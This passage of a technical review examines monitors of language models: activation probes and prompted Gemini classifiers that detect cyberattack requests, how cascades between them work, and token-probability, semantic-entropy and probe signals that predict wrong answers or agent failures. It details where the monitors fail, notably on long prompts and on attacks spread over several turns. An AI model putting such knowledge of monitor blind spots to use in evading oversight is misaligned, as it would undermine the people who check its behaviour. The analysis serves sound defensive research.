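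The gap between averaging and taking a maximum is sometimes smaller. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared ways of combining scores to detect hallucinations in answers that averaged between about 190 and 980 tokens. Taking a maximum gave the best mean result in all six conditions, but two other methods came within half a point of it in the condition with the largest model and longest answers. Attention can also do worse than a plain mean on longer texts. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, attention probes moved from one model to another came closest to mean probes on short completions and remained substantially worse on long ones. Balancing the harmful and harmless training examples and using stronger regularisation narrowed the gap but did not close it.

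### Training on long prompts, or searching for a better design

Training on long prompts can also solve the problem. An ordinary attention probe that Kramár and colleagues trained this way missed 1.34% of long attacks and flagged 1.17% of long harmless prompts. This type of probe can therefore distinguish the two, but it did not learn to do so from short examples.

Training this way cost 22 times as much. In a model as wide as Llama-3.3-70B, one layer's activations take up about 15 gigabytes for a 900,000-token prompt, compared with 16 megabytes for a 1,000-token prompt. Gemini's dimensions are confidential, but its activations for long prompts did not all fit in the processors' memory at once, so the researchers had to build a system to move them in and out during training. A 22-fold increase in a small one-off cost may be acceptable for a single probe that will screen a large service, but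 it matters more to researchers who want to train thousands of candidate probes.

Scoring long prompts is much easier than training on them. An attention probe appears to need the weights of all earlier tokens at every step, but it can update its result with

A(n+1) = A(n) + β·[v(n+1) − A(n)]

where A(n) is the weighted average so far, v(n+1) is the new token's score, and β is the new token's share of the total weight. The probe stores only A(n) and the logarithm of the total weight for each head. A rolling-attention probe also has to store the scores in its current window. The small neural network that comes first does more work than a linear probe would. Its first layer has 100 outputs, which at Llama's width would take about 1.6 million operations per token, a hundred times as many as a linear reading and still only about one 85,000th of the model's own computation.

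Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to generate and train about 2,500 probe designs, starting from an attention probe. AlphaEvolve has a language model repeatedly rewrite programs and keeps the ones that score best. The search produced designs similar to MultiMax without being given them. Its final design uses both the highest and the lowest values across the tokens, and it performed about as well as the rolling-attention probe. The comparison slightly favours the search because its feedback included some long prompts, although the researchers later retrained the final design on the same data as the other probes.

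They also trained each probe from 100 random seeds, which set the starting values of its weights, and kept the one with the lowest error on the validation data. Compared with the median seed, this lowered the test error modestly, by 0.8 percentage points on average across designs and by 0.3 points for the median design. For the selected probe, the error fell only from 2.7% to 2.6%. The choice of design mattered far more, since the median mean-pooled linear probe had an error of 6.4%. Choosing a seed helped most with some of the MultiMax variants, whose results varied widely between seeds, but it made the moving-average probe slightly worse. For most designs, another seed would have done clearly better on the test data, but it did not have the lowest error on the validation data, which contained no long prompts.

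### One number from nine error rates

The test errors in these comparisons combine the results on all nine test sets:

test error = Σ w(i)·e(i) / Σ w(i)

Here e(i) is the error rate on one set. The weight w(i) is 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, short or long, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. One more percentage point of false alarms on ordinary short prompts counts as much as ten more points of misses on one set of attacks. Kramár and colleagues chose these weights because attacks are rare and ordinary users should almost never trigger the system, while they accept an occasional false alarm on a security question. They used the same formula on the validation data to choose each probe's threshold.

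The next table compares the probes with three Gemini models that the researchers prompted to classify the same inputs.

| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Short security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.5% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 20.9% | 2.21% |
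| Rolling attention (selected) | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 25.5% | 11.4% | 27.4% | 3.71% |
| Linear, mean | 1.05% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.0% | 16.8% | 11.4% | 5.4% | 8.63% |

The selected probe did better than Flash Lite and somewhat worse than Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the language models' cost. Kramár and colleagues write that a variant with the same training, which takes the maximum over single tokens when scoring, beats all the language models. But in their table, this variant has an error of 2.50%, which is higher than the errors of both Flash and Pro.

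The published totals also don't match the formula. They fit a weight of 2 on missed attacks, but the stated weight is 5. With a weight of 5, the same error rates would give about 3.1% for Flash and 4.2% for the selected probe, which widens Flash's lead from 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points.

The ranking depends on how heavily the metric weights missed attacks. In an earlier version, with a stated weight of 1 on misses, the selected probe scored 0.88% and Flash 1.32%. The probe used a stricter threshold chosen to suit those weights, while the prompted Flash model gives only a verdict and has no threshold to adjust. At that setting, the probe flagged only 0.21% of ordinary short prompts, but it missed 17% of short attacks, 10% of long ones and 39% of multi-turn ones. An operator therefore needs the separate error rates as well as the combined score.

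Even the 0.7% false positive rate is high for a detector that acts alone. The selected probe would flag about 7,000 of every million harmless coding prompts. Anthropic's complete system flagged 0.05% of its traffic, although that traffic was different and a text classifier first checked what its own probe had flagged.

Kramár and colleagues report that the selected probe beat the standard attention probe in more than 99.6% of simulated repetitions of the training and selection procedure. It beat the AlphaEvolve design in 51%, so neither is clearly better. The simulations resample the random seeds but keep the test prompts fixed. The advantage over the attention probe is therefore not due to a lucky seed, but the simulations don't account for the uncertainty from small test sets, which is considerable for some kinds of prompt.

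### Attacks spread over several turns

The rolling design did much less to solve the multi-turn problem. In these synthetic conversations, the user starts with harmless or ambiguous questions and becomes openly malicious only later. The selected probe missed 26.3% of them, about twice as many as Flash. The moving-average probe missed 5.4%, but it also flagged 75.4% of the harmless security conversations, so its low miss rate is of little use.

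Training on long prompts did not help here either. The attention probe trained on them still missed 29.3% of the multi-turn attacks, so length alone is unlikely to be the cause. One possible reason is a lack of examples, since the training data included 1,928 short attacks and only 41 multi-turn ones. Another is that the intent of such a conversation may depend on how its parts fit together. A window of ten tokens can reflect earlier turns only if the language model has carried the relevant information into the activations at those positions. Kramár and colleagues did not test these explanations separately. They conclude that broad generalisation needs both a suitable design and varied training data.

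Flash caught more of these attacks but also raised more false alarms. The test included only 61 harmless security conversations, of which Flash flagged 12 (19.7%) and the selected probe flagged seven (11.5%).

### Sending uncertain prompts to Gemini

In Kramár and colleagues' two-threshold cascade, the probe alone accepts or flags the clear cases, and Flash classifies only those scoring between the thresholds. In Anthropic's cascade, the probe cannot stop an exchange without the text classifier, however high the probe's score.

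To find good thresholds, the researchers sort the prompts by probe score and start with a policy that sends them all to Flash. They then calculate how the number of errors and Flash calls would change if the probe handled some of the prompts at either end. For example, if the ten lowest-scoring prompts are all harmless and Flash would wrongly flag one of them, letting the probe accept all ten saves ten calls and removes an error. If the next ten include an attack that Flash would have caught, accepting them saves ten more calls but misses the attack, which may or may not be worth it. The same calculation applies at the top of the ranking, where the probe flags prompts without calling Flash. The choices at the two ends don't affect each other, so a simple procedure can always take whichever step adds the least error per call saved.

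If the probe is more reliable than Flash when its scores are very high or very low, sending those prompts to Flash adds errors as well as cost. The cascade's error was lowest when it deferred about 8% of prompts to Flash, and rose when it deferred more. At 8%, its error was lower than that of Flash alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. Flash was also a better second stage than Pro at every level of spending, even though the cost estimate favored Pro by leaving out its reasoning tokens.

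The figure of one-fiftieth is hard to reconcile with the deferral rate. If every call costs the same, sending 8% of prompts to Flash costs about a twelfth as much as sending all of them. The paper's appendix in one place gives the deferral rate as about 3%, which would reduce the cost to about one thirty-third. The saving could be larger if the deferred prompts were much shorter than average, since cost rises with length, but Kramár and colleagues do not give this explanation. The evidence seems to support a saving of at least tenfold, but not an exact multiple.

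The gain in accuracy is also uncertain. The confidence intervals are wide, and they overlap for most of the settings compared. The researchers drew the reported curve by trying thresholds on the test data, which tends to make the best point look better than it would on new data. They consider this a minor problem because the search varied only one quantity. There is good evidence that a cascade can keep about the same accuracy as Flash with much less computation, but weaker evidence that it is more accurate.

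### Other tasks on an open model

Outsiders cannot repeat the Gemini experiments, because the model's activations and the traffic are private. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tested their designs on Gemma-2-9B, using public classification datasets about truthfulness, ethics and news topics. Their table gives these median AUROCs:

| Probe | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| Attention | 0.983 |
| AlphaEvolve, final design | 0.983 |
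| Rolling attention | 0.979 |
| Logistic regression from an earlier study | 0.951 |
| Linear, trained like the other probes | 0.815 |

The same appendix's text gives slightly lower medians for several of these, but the order is similar. The attention probe that missed 88% of long attacks did as well as any other design here, where the training and test examples came from the same source. A developer who expects no major shift in the data would have little reason to prefer the rolling version. These results support the view that the designs are generally good, but they don't measure performance on long contexts.

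The last row also casts some doubt on the linear baselines in the Gemini experiments. Kramár and colleagues attribute the low score in that row to training settings they had tuned for probes with at least ten times as many parameters, and logistic regression did much better on the same tasks. If the same settings hurt the linear probes for Gemini, a carefully trained one might have come closer to the selected probe on short prompts. Better training would probably not have made the mean work on long prompts, because the attention probe did not have this problem and still missed most of the attacks.

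### Use in Gemini

The study's findings informed probes that Google has since deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues do not give the deployed design, its thresholds, or its flag and miss rates on live traffic. The deployment shows that Google considers probes practical for this purpose, but the evidence of their accuracy comes from the test sets. The new designs also do little to make probes less vulnerable to deliberate evasion.

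Google's public descriptions of newer models are less specific. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that, on the model's general release in October 2026, Google protects it with three layers of real-time safeguards. The first analyses the request and the surrounding conversation, the second uses internal components to detect dangerous inputs that seem harmless, and the third monitors the model's reasoning and can interrupt the conversation. The second layer could include activation probes, but the description does not name the technique.

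## Token probabilities and repeated sampling as signals of a wrong answer

The detectors discussed so far flag harmful or high-stakes text. A wrong answer can read exactly like a right one, so detecting one requires other evidence, such as the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it generated.

### Scores from a single answer

Suppose a model answers a question about a bridge with "It opened in 1934." The answer has five tokens, counting the full stop.

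| Token | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| It | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| opened | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| in | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 1934 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| . | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The surprisal of a token is its negative log-probability. Whether the answer here is right depends on the year, which had a probability of only 0.30. Its surprisal of 1.20 is the highest in the answer and signals the problem. The mean surprisal is only 0.28, the same as if every token had a probability of 0.76, so the answer looks safe by that measure. It would even rank as slightly safer than an answer whose five tokens all had a probability of 0.75.

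The surprisals add up to 1.39, which corresponds to a probability of 0.25 for the whole sentence. The total keeps the full effect of the unlikely year, but it also rises with length. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each total 1.05, while two tokens with a probability of 0.7 each total 0.71. The longer answer therefore gets the higher risk score, although each of its tokens was more probable.

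Surprisal depends on which token the decoding rule chose, whereas entropy and margin describe the candidates at that position. Entropy is −Σ p·ln(p), summed over the vocabulary, and it is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. The margin is the difference between the two highest probabilities. Suppose the model outputs "1934", which had a probability of 0.30 and therefore a surprisal of 1.20. If three other years had probabilities of 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20, the entropy would be 1.37 and the margin 0.02, because no year was clearly the most probable. If one other year had 0.69 and another had 0.01, the surprisal would still be 1.20, but the entropy would be 0.66 and the margin 0.39. In that case, random sampling picked "1934" even though another year was much more probable.

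As described earlier, any of these scores can signal a wrong answer when the model was only choosing between several good wordings, such as "It", "The bridge" or "In" at the start of the answer. They all miss confident errors, such as a wrong date that the model may give a probability of 0.97 because the training data often repeated it.

### Spikes within an answer

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, measured how often a low mean hides a risky token. They sorted nearly 1,900 answers into three groups by mean risk, then split each group by the size of the spike, meaning how far the riskiest part of an answer exceeded its mean. In the group with the lowest mean risk, 22.4% of the answers with small spikes were wrong, compared with 55.4% of those with large spikes. In the group with the highest mean risk, the rates were 85.0% and 90.4%. Checking for spikes therefore helps most when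 mean risk is low.

TRACE combines three measurements into a score that needs no labels:

risk = 0.4·D + 0.4·M + 0.2·L

D is the average token entropy, with early tokens weighted more heavily. M is the highest entropy in any window of four tokens, and L is the total surprisal divided by the fourth root of the number of tokens. A second version, TRACE+, feeds similar features and the answer's length into a logistic regression trained on labelled answers. Xu and colleagues tested both versions on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with four sets of questions, covering trivia, arithmetic, several languages and common misconceptions.

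| Score | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 0.717 |
| Mean log-probability | 0.719 |
| Total log-probability | 0.758 |
| TRACE | 0.772 |
| TRACE+ | 0.792 |

The least probable token was no better than the mean. The total did much better than either, perhaps because longer answers were more often wrong in these tests. Length also accounts for much of TRACE+'s advantage. Removing the length feature lowered its AUROC to 0.757, while removing the local entropy features lowered it only to 0.786. Length is not the whole explanation, though, because TRACE+ still did best within groups of short, medium and long answers.

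Detection accuracy depended far more on the kind of error than on the choice of formula. TRACE+ had an AUROC of 0.927 for wrong numbers, 0.836 for wrong names or phrases, and 0.607 for unsupported factual claims. An arithmetic slip often coincides with a spike in uncertainty at the wrong digit, but a misconception learned from the training data may produce no spike.

Focusing on the tokens with the highest surprisal brought no clear benefit on longer mathematical answers. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) averages the highest 10% of surprisals in the text that follows a model's hidden reasoning. Averaging limits the effect of any single odd word, since raising one token's surprisal by 1 in a 100-token answer raises the score by at most 0.1. Across 36 combinations of model, dataset and token budget, the score did better than the plain mean in 18 and worse in 18. Scoring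 only the final boxed answer can be worse than either. In one pair of cases, that method accepted a wrong integer that the model was confident in and rejected a correct expression containing a square root.

Chen and Li also turn the score into a rule for withholding answers. Suppose an operator has 199 labelled problems and wants wrong answers to reach users on at most 6.5% of problems. The operator sorts the scores of the wrong answers from lowest to highest, takes the 13th as the cutoff (200 × 0.065 = 13), and shows users only answers that score below it. At most 12 wrong answers in the labelled set score below the cutoff. If new problems come from the same population, the expected rate of wrong answers reaching users is at most 6.5%.

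On Omni-MATH, a difficult mathematics benchmark, this rule cut the share of problems on which a trained Qwen3-8B submitted a wrong answer from 30.3% to 5.8%. These percentages are of all problems, including those on which the system withheld its answer. With the rule, it submitted correct answers to only 16.6% of problems, so about a quarter of its submitted answers were wrong.

### Sampling answers and grouping them by meaning

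An operator can generate more tokens to separate uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, have the model answer the same question ten times with random sampling. Another model then sorts the answers into groups, putting two answers together if each logically implies the other. In the simplest version, the score is

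semantic entropy = −Σ p(k)·ln p(k)

where p(k) is the share of the answers in group k. The table works through two questions with ten sampled answers each.

| Question | Sampled answers | Entropy of exact wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | "Paris" (4), "It's Paris" (3), "The capital is Paris" (2), "Paris, France" (1) | 1.28 | 0 |
| When did the bridge open? | "1934" (6), "1932" (3), "1936" (1) | 0.90 | 0.90 |

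Counting exact wordings makes the question about France look more uncertain, although all ten answers agree. Grouping them by meaning reverses the ranking.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of task and model. Its mean AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy computed from token probabilities without grouping answers by meaning. That baseline also used several sampled answers, so the improvement came from the grouping and not from generating extra tokens.

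The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct protein variant and sometimes a different one. If a model repeats the same misconception ten times, the semantic entropy is zero, so the method misses the error. The grouping can also make a correct answer look uncertain, as it did when it separated answers giving the year 1998 from answers giving 1 October 1998. The score applies to the question rather than to a particular answer, so in the bridge example, "1934" and "1936" both get 0.90.

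Sampling ten answers generates ten times as many tokens as sampling one. For 20-token answers from Llama-3.3-70B, that takes 2.8 × 10^13 operations, more than a billion times as many as a linear probe. The total increase is smaller if the server processes the question only once. With a 100-token question, ten extra samples then raise the computation for the whole exchange by a factor of about 2.7. Grouping the answers adds between 9 and 45 comparisons, each in two directions, but a small model can do them. Longer texts need more work. To check biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split each one into claims, generated questions about each claim, and sampled three new answers to each question.

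Ou and colleagues tested 21 uncertainty methods on five models and found that two methods based on agreement among samples did best overall, although the ranking changed with the task and with whether the model reasoned before answering. Every method gave larger models lower uncertainty scores, so a threshold set on a small model may flag too few errors on a large one.

Repeated sampling is a weak signal of a wrong answer when the samples barely differ. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) resampled tool calls from two agents built on closed frontier models, and 94% to 96% of the repeated calls were identical. For these agents, agreement among five samples predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.76 to 0.81 for two other agents whose outputs varied more.

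### Predicting semantic entropy from activations

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, tried to keep the benefit of sampling without sampling extra answers to every question. For each training question, they generated one ordinary answer and stored an activation, then sampled ten more answers and calculated their semantic entropy. They trained a linear probe to predict from the activation whether the entropy was high or low. In use, the probe needs only one activation, and the model generates no extra answers.

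The threshold between high and low values was the one that minimised the sum of squared distances between each value and its group's mean. For the values 0, 0, 0.3, 1.6 and 2.0, a split after 0.3 gives a sum of 0.14, while a split before it gives 1.58, so the first three count as low.

Training the probe requires no answer key, because the labels come from the model's own samples. An operator can use any suitable questions from its traffic, though it has to generate ten samples per question once to create the labels. Kossen and colleagues read the activation either at the end of the answer or at the last token of the question. Reading it at the last token of the question gives a score before the model has written anything.

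In tests on five models and four question-answering datasets, the probes performed worse than the sampling methods, which use about ten times as much compute. But they generalized to new tasks better than probes trained directly on whether answers were correct. Kossen and colleagues suggest that semantic entropy is easier to read from activations because it is a property of the model, while correctness depends on outside facts. Because the probes predict semantic entropy rather than correctness, even a perfect one would give a low score to a misconception that the model repeats every time.

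### Choosing where to rewrite faulty code

A token score can also show which part of an answer to revise. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?*, used several such scores while models wrote programs. After each new statement, their system checks the syntax and runs the public tests. If a check fails, the system deletes the program from some earlier point onward and has the model continue from there. The error message usually determines that point. If the reported line is unusable or has already failed repeatedly, the system goes back to the statement with the highest uncertainty.

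The test that isolates the contribution of uncertainty used one model, CodeLlama-7B, on the 164 programming tasks of HumanEval. Ordinary generation solved 23% of the tasks, rollback guided by error messages solved 33%, and adding the uncertainty score raised this to 39%, or about ten more tasks. Wu and colleagues ran each condition once and did no significance tests, so the size of the gain is uncertain. In a separate comparison with equal token budgets, the full system solved 41.5% of the tasks, compared with 32.3% for rollback to the reported line. The full system also generated fewer tokens on average, 644 against 935.

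Uncertainty was highest around errors that break a program's structure, averaging 1.85 for syntax errors and 1.51 for indentation errors. The signal was weaker for mistakes in otherwise well-formed code, averaging 0.94 for undefined names and 0.70 for invalid values. These mistakes are also harder for a reader to notice. Wu and colleagues conclude that uncertainty is more useful for locating a fault than for predicting whether the final program will work.

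No score was consistently the best. Maximum token entropy and mean surprisal did well most often. Scores that required five forward passes per token had no consistent advantage over them. Computing the entropy took 2% to 4% of the running time in the two diagnostic runs.

### A second model's verdict on an agent's actions

An operator who cannot see an agent's token probabilities can use another model's instead. Zhao and colleagues give an open model the agent's context, tool descriptions and proposed action, then read probabilities from the open model. They used Qwen3-32B for most tests.

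The simplest method is to ask the model whether the action is correct and compute P(YES) / [P(YES) + P(NO)] for the next token. If YES has a probability of 0.54 and NO has 0.06, the score is 0.9. This is a text monitor whose score comes from one token's probability, much like the prompted monitors in the high-stakes study. When Zhao and colleagues had the same model write a confidence from 0 to 100 instead, the AUROC was 0.09 to 0.18 lower than with the token probability on five of six datasets.

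Another method measures the probability the second model assigns to the values in the agent's tool call, such as an order number or a date. Common values may be probable whatever the user asked for, so a variant takes each value's log-probability with the request and subtracts its log-probability without it. If a currency code has a probability of 0.90 with the request and 0.88 without it, the difference in log-probability is 0.02, so the request provides almost no evidence for that value. An order number with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.0001 has a difference of 9.0, which shows that it matches the request.

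The table compares these methods with the agent's own stated confidence, for different kinds of error.

| What may be wrong | Yes-or-no verdict | Probability of the values | Agent's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An entire coding task (AppWorld) | 0.894 | not defined | 0.788 |
| A turn of tool use | 0.733 | 0.633 | 0.703 |
| Values in nested tool calls | 0.594 | 0.643 | 0.620 |
| A required value is missing | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.528 |
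| The choice of function | 0.592 | not defined | 0.624 |

The second model's verdict worked best when that model could judge the action as a whole, but it was close to chance when a required value was missing. The probability of the values was better at detecting errors in the details. Comparing the agent's choice of function with four alternatives reached 0.681 for errors in that choice. An operator who doesn't know which error to expect can average the scores' rankings. In the tests, this average was never more than 0.019 below the best available method.

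The strongest result, on AppWorld, holds for only one of the two agents. The other agent assessed its own work well there, and the second model did not beat that self-assessment. The second model may also assign a higher probability to a wrong call than to the correct one if the wrong value is common and the correct value is unusual. The operator therefore needs labelled examples to check whether high or low scores indicate errors.

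This method needs a forward pass through another model, unlike a reading from the agent's own computation. A 32-billion-parameter model performs about 6.4 × 10^14 operations to read 10,000 tokens, as many as Llama-3.3-70B needs to generate about 4,600 tokens. Zhao and colleagues measured median delays of 123 to 159 milliseconds with a smaller, 14-billion-parameter model. That size was enough for judging values, but the verdict was usually better with 32 billion parameters. Running the second model while the tool is working hides the delay but does not reduce the computation, and the check cannot prevent a harmful action if the tool has already started.

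Zhao and colleagues also showed the score to the agent after each step. Success on a set of command-line tasks rose from 39.9% to 51.8%, significantly more than when the agent saw random numbers. On AppWorld, success rose from 59.5% to 73.1%, but random numbers helped just as much, so the improvement is no evidence that the score's content was useful there. Failed steps on AppWorld usually produced error messages, which already showed the agent what had gone wrong, whereas half of the wrong command-line steps produced none.

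### Access, sampling settings and calibration

Researchers give conflicting accounts of whether commercial interfaces provide token probabilities. Zhao and colleagues write that the frontier chat interfaces hide them, while Chen and Li describe them as routinely available from hosted services. Access can also change. GPT-4 exposed no probabilities when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, but it did by the time they published.

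The signals also differ in how much detail they require from the interface. The mean, total and highest surprisal require only the log-probability of each chosen token. The margin requires log-probabilities for at least the two most probable tokens, and exact entropy requires the whole distribution. Scoring an action that another model wrote requires log-probabilities for input text, which an interface may not return even if it provides them for generated text. The simplest form of semantic entropy requires only the sampled answers.

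Sampling settings can change what a log-probability means. Temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose total probability reaches a chosen level. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities in the same way. If top-k sampling keeps only the first two of the four candidate years in the earlier example, the probability of "1934" rises from 0.30 to 0.52 and its surprisal falls from 1.20 to 0.66, even though the model has received no new information about the bridge. An operator should therefore record probabilities before these adjustments, or set a new threshold whenever the settings change.

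Truncation also affects repeated sampling. When k is 1, all ten answers are the same, so the semantic entropy is zero for every question. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, point out that choosing a temperature effectively means using a different language model, and that researchers have a limited understanding of how sampling affects uncertainty estimates.

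Post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into an assistant, can weaken the link between probability and accuracy. Suppose that for one kind of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and the model cannot tell which case it faces. Training to predict text has its lowest loss when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. Training that rewards correct answers instead favours a probability of 1, because a model that chooses A with probability q has an expected accuracy of 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which is highest when q is 1. The model's probability for A then overstates how often A is right. Developers often penalise large departures from the original model, which limits this effect. The near-identical tool calls that Zhao and colleagues observed fit this pattern, but low-temperature sampling or easy tasks could also produce them.

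Calibrating the scores afterwards can correct the probabilities if the labelled examples resemble the questions in use. Xu and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They trained TRACE+ on three sets of questions and tested it on a fourth, multilingual set. It still ranked the answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.814, but its probabilities were less accurate than a constant prediction of 50%, with a Brier score of 0.347 compared with 0.25.

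### Log-probabilities and probes on the same answers

Probes show no consistent advantage in direct comparisons. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a probe on the model's internal states had a mean AUROC of 0.766, compared with 0.758 for total log-probability and 0.772 for TRACE. Only the probe needed labelled training data and access to the activations. Results were also close on Farquhar and colleagues' tasks, at 0.687 for a classifier trained on the final activation and 0.691 for entropy without grouping, though the entropy required repeated sampling.

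Activation probes and token probabilities use overlapping information because the model computes its next-token probabilities from the last layer's activation. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence of this overlap from a different task, distinguishing grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Adding log-probabilities to an activation probe improved it little, and a linear model could recover much of the log-probability from the activations. These results may not apply to detecting wrong answers, since a grammatical sentence can be false.

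Activations did better than log-probabilities early in a response. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that run the same layers several times, and tried to predict whether an answer would be correct from the prompt and the first 16 to 128 generated tokens. Log-probabilities alone had an AUROC of 0.530, barely above guessing, while activations had 0.683. Combining log-probabilities with simple features of the question gave 0.681, and adding activations to that combination gave 0.734, a gain of 0.053 with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Much of the activations' apparent advantage may therefore have come from recognising difficult questions, although they were still somewhat predictive when the study compared two answers to the same question.

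## Predicting failure before an answer or partway through an agent's run

An operator who can predict failure early enough can send a hard question to a stronger model instead of generating a wrong answer, or stop an agent whose run is likely to fail. This can save the computation needed for the whole answer or the rest of the run, which is much more than the computation saved by replacing a text monitor with a probe.

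### Predicting success from the end of the prompt

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained linear probes to predict a model's success on mathematics and programming questions. The probes read activations at the last few tokens of the chat prompt, which are formatting tokens that close the user's turn and open the model's. At these tokens, the model has processed the whole question but has not yet generated any of its answer. The researchers tried each of these positions at every layer, chose the best combination on validation questions, and tested it once on new ones.

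They trained separate probes for three targets. The expected success rate is the share of sampled answers that are correct. Human difficulty measures how hard a question is for students, based on their results in the AMC, a school mathematics competition, and a statistical method similar to the one used for chess ratings. Binary success is whether a single answer, or the most common of five, is correct. For programming questions, it is whether at least one of five programs is correct.

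The baselines were the question's length in words, a linear model that uses word frequencies, and a small neural network that uses the same activations as the linear probe. The table gives rank correlations on AMC questions. A correlation of 1 means the predicted and true orders match, and 0 means they are unrelated. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b has three levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Human difficulty, probe | Success rate, probe | Success rate, word frequencies | Success rate, length |
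|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The probes predicted what students find hard better than they predicted the model's own success rate. The gap widened with reasoning effort, as gpt-oss-20b began to solve problems that students find hard. The decline in predicting the model's success may come partly from noise in the measured success rate, because the researchers sampled only five answers per question from gpt-oss-20b, compared with 50 from the smaller models. The probe for the model's own success still predicted the model's failures better than the human difficulty ratings did.

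The next table gives AUROCs for predicting whether gpt-oss-20b's most common answer would be correct. Each pair lists the linear probe's AUROC first and the word-frequency model's second.

| Questions | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.848 / 0.771 | 0.842 / 0.781 | 0.855 / 0.783 |
| AMC | 0.793 / 0.692 | 0.735 / 0.649 | 0.691 / 0.625 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.767 / 0.670 | 0.660 / 0.580 | 0.680 / 0.627 |
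| AIME (a harder competition) | 0.731 / 0.602 | 0.600 / 0.528 | 0.375 / 0.339 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that more reasoning makes success harder to predict, because the probe's mean AUROC on mathematics fell from 0.78 to 0.64. That mean leaves out AMC and gives the other three sets equal weight. Most of the fall came from AIME, which had 30 test questions and a 96% success rate, so probably only one or two failures. On MATH, with 5,000 test questions, the AUROC did not fall. The decline on AMC, with nearly 3,000 test questions, is better evidence for their conclusion. A neural-network probe raised the mean at high effort to 0.76, but this gain came entirely from AIME.

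On programming questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.91 for a 3-billion-parameter coding model that solved only 14% of them, and between 0.67 and 0.71 for gpt-oss-20b. Word frequencies alone gave an AUROC of 0.86 for the coding model, so much of what the probe detected in that model was also present in the question's wording.

### Choosing a model for each question

Lugoloobi and colleagues used the predictions to choose among five options: two 7-billion-parameter models and gpt-oss-20b at its three effort levels. Each option i had its own probe, and each question x went to the option with the highest value of

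p(i, x) − λ·c(i)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, c is the option's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost counts. Suppose a small model has a predicted chance of 0.80 and a cost of 0.1, and a large model has a predicted chance of 0.95 and a cost of 1.0. With λ at 0.2, the small model scores 0.78 and the large one 0.75, so the question goes to the small model. With λ at 0.1, the scores are 0.79 and 0.85, so it goes to the large model.

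The table shows the results on MATH. Every option uses a majority vote over five samples, and the costs are in dollars at a commercial provider's prices.

| Policy | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B for every question | 82.7% | 3.28 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort, for every question | 91.4% | 11.78 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort, for every question | 92.0% | 40.00 |
| Random choice | 88.9% | 15.43 |
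| Probe, λ = 0.2 | 91.7% | 10.35 |
| Probe, λ = 0.1, counting the prompt's cost on all five options | 92.1% | 12.56 |
| Perfect knowledge of which option succeeds | 95.7% | 6.37 |

The study's headline saving of 70% is relative to using high effort for every question. Using medium effort for every question also saves 70% and loses only 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. Compared with medium effort, the probe at λ = 0.2 cut the cost by 12% and raised accuracy slightly. Choosing by the agreement among sampled answers reached 92.4% accuracy and cost $77.88, because every option had to answer every question first.

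On AIME 2025, the probe matched the 93.3% accuracy of high effort at a cost of $1.13 instead of $1.74. The benchmark has only 30 questions, so one different answer would change the accuracy by 3.3 points. On GSM8K, the cheap Qwen model was as accurate as any other option. Using it for every question cost $0.43, and the probe reached the same accuracy for $0.47. Predictions for individual questions help little when one cheap model is the best choice for almost all of them.

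### Asking the model for its chance of success

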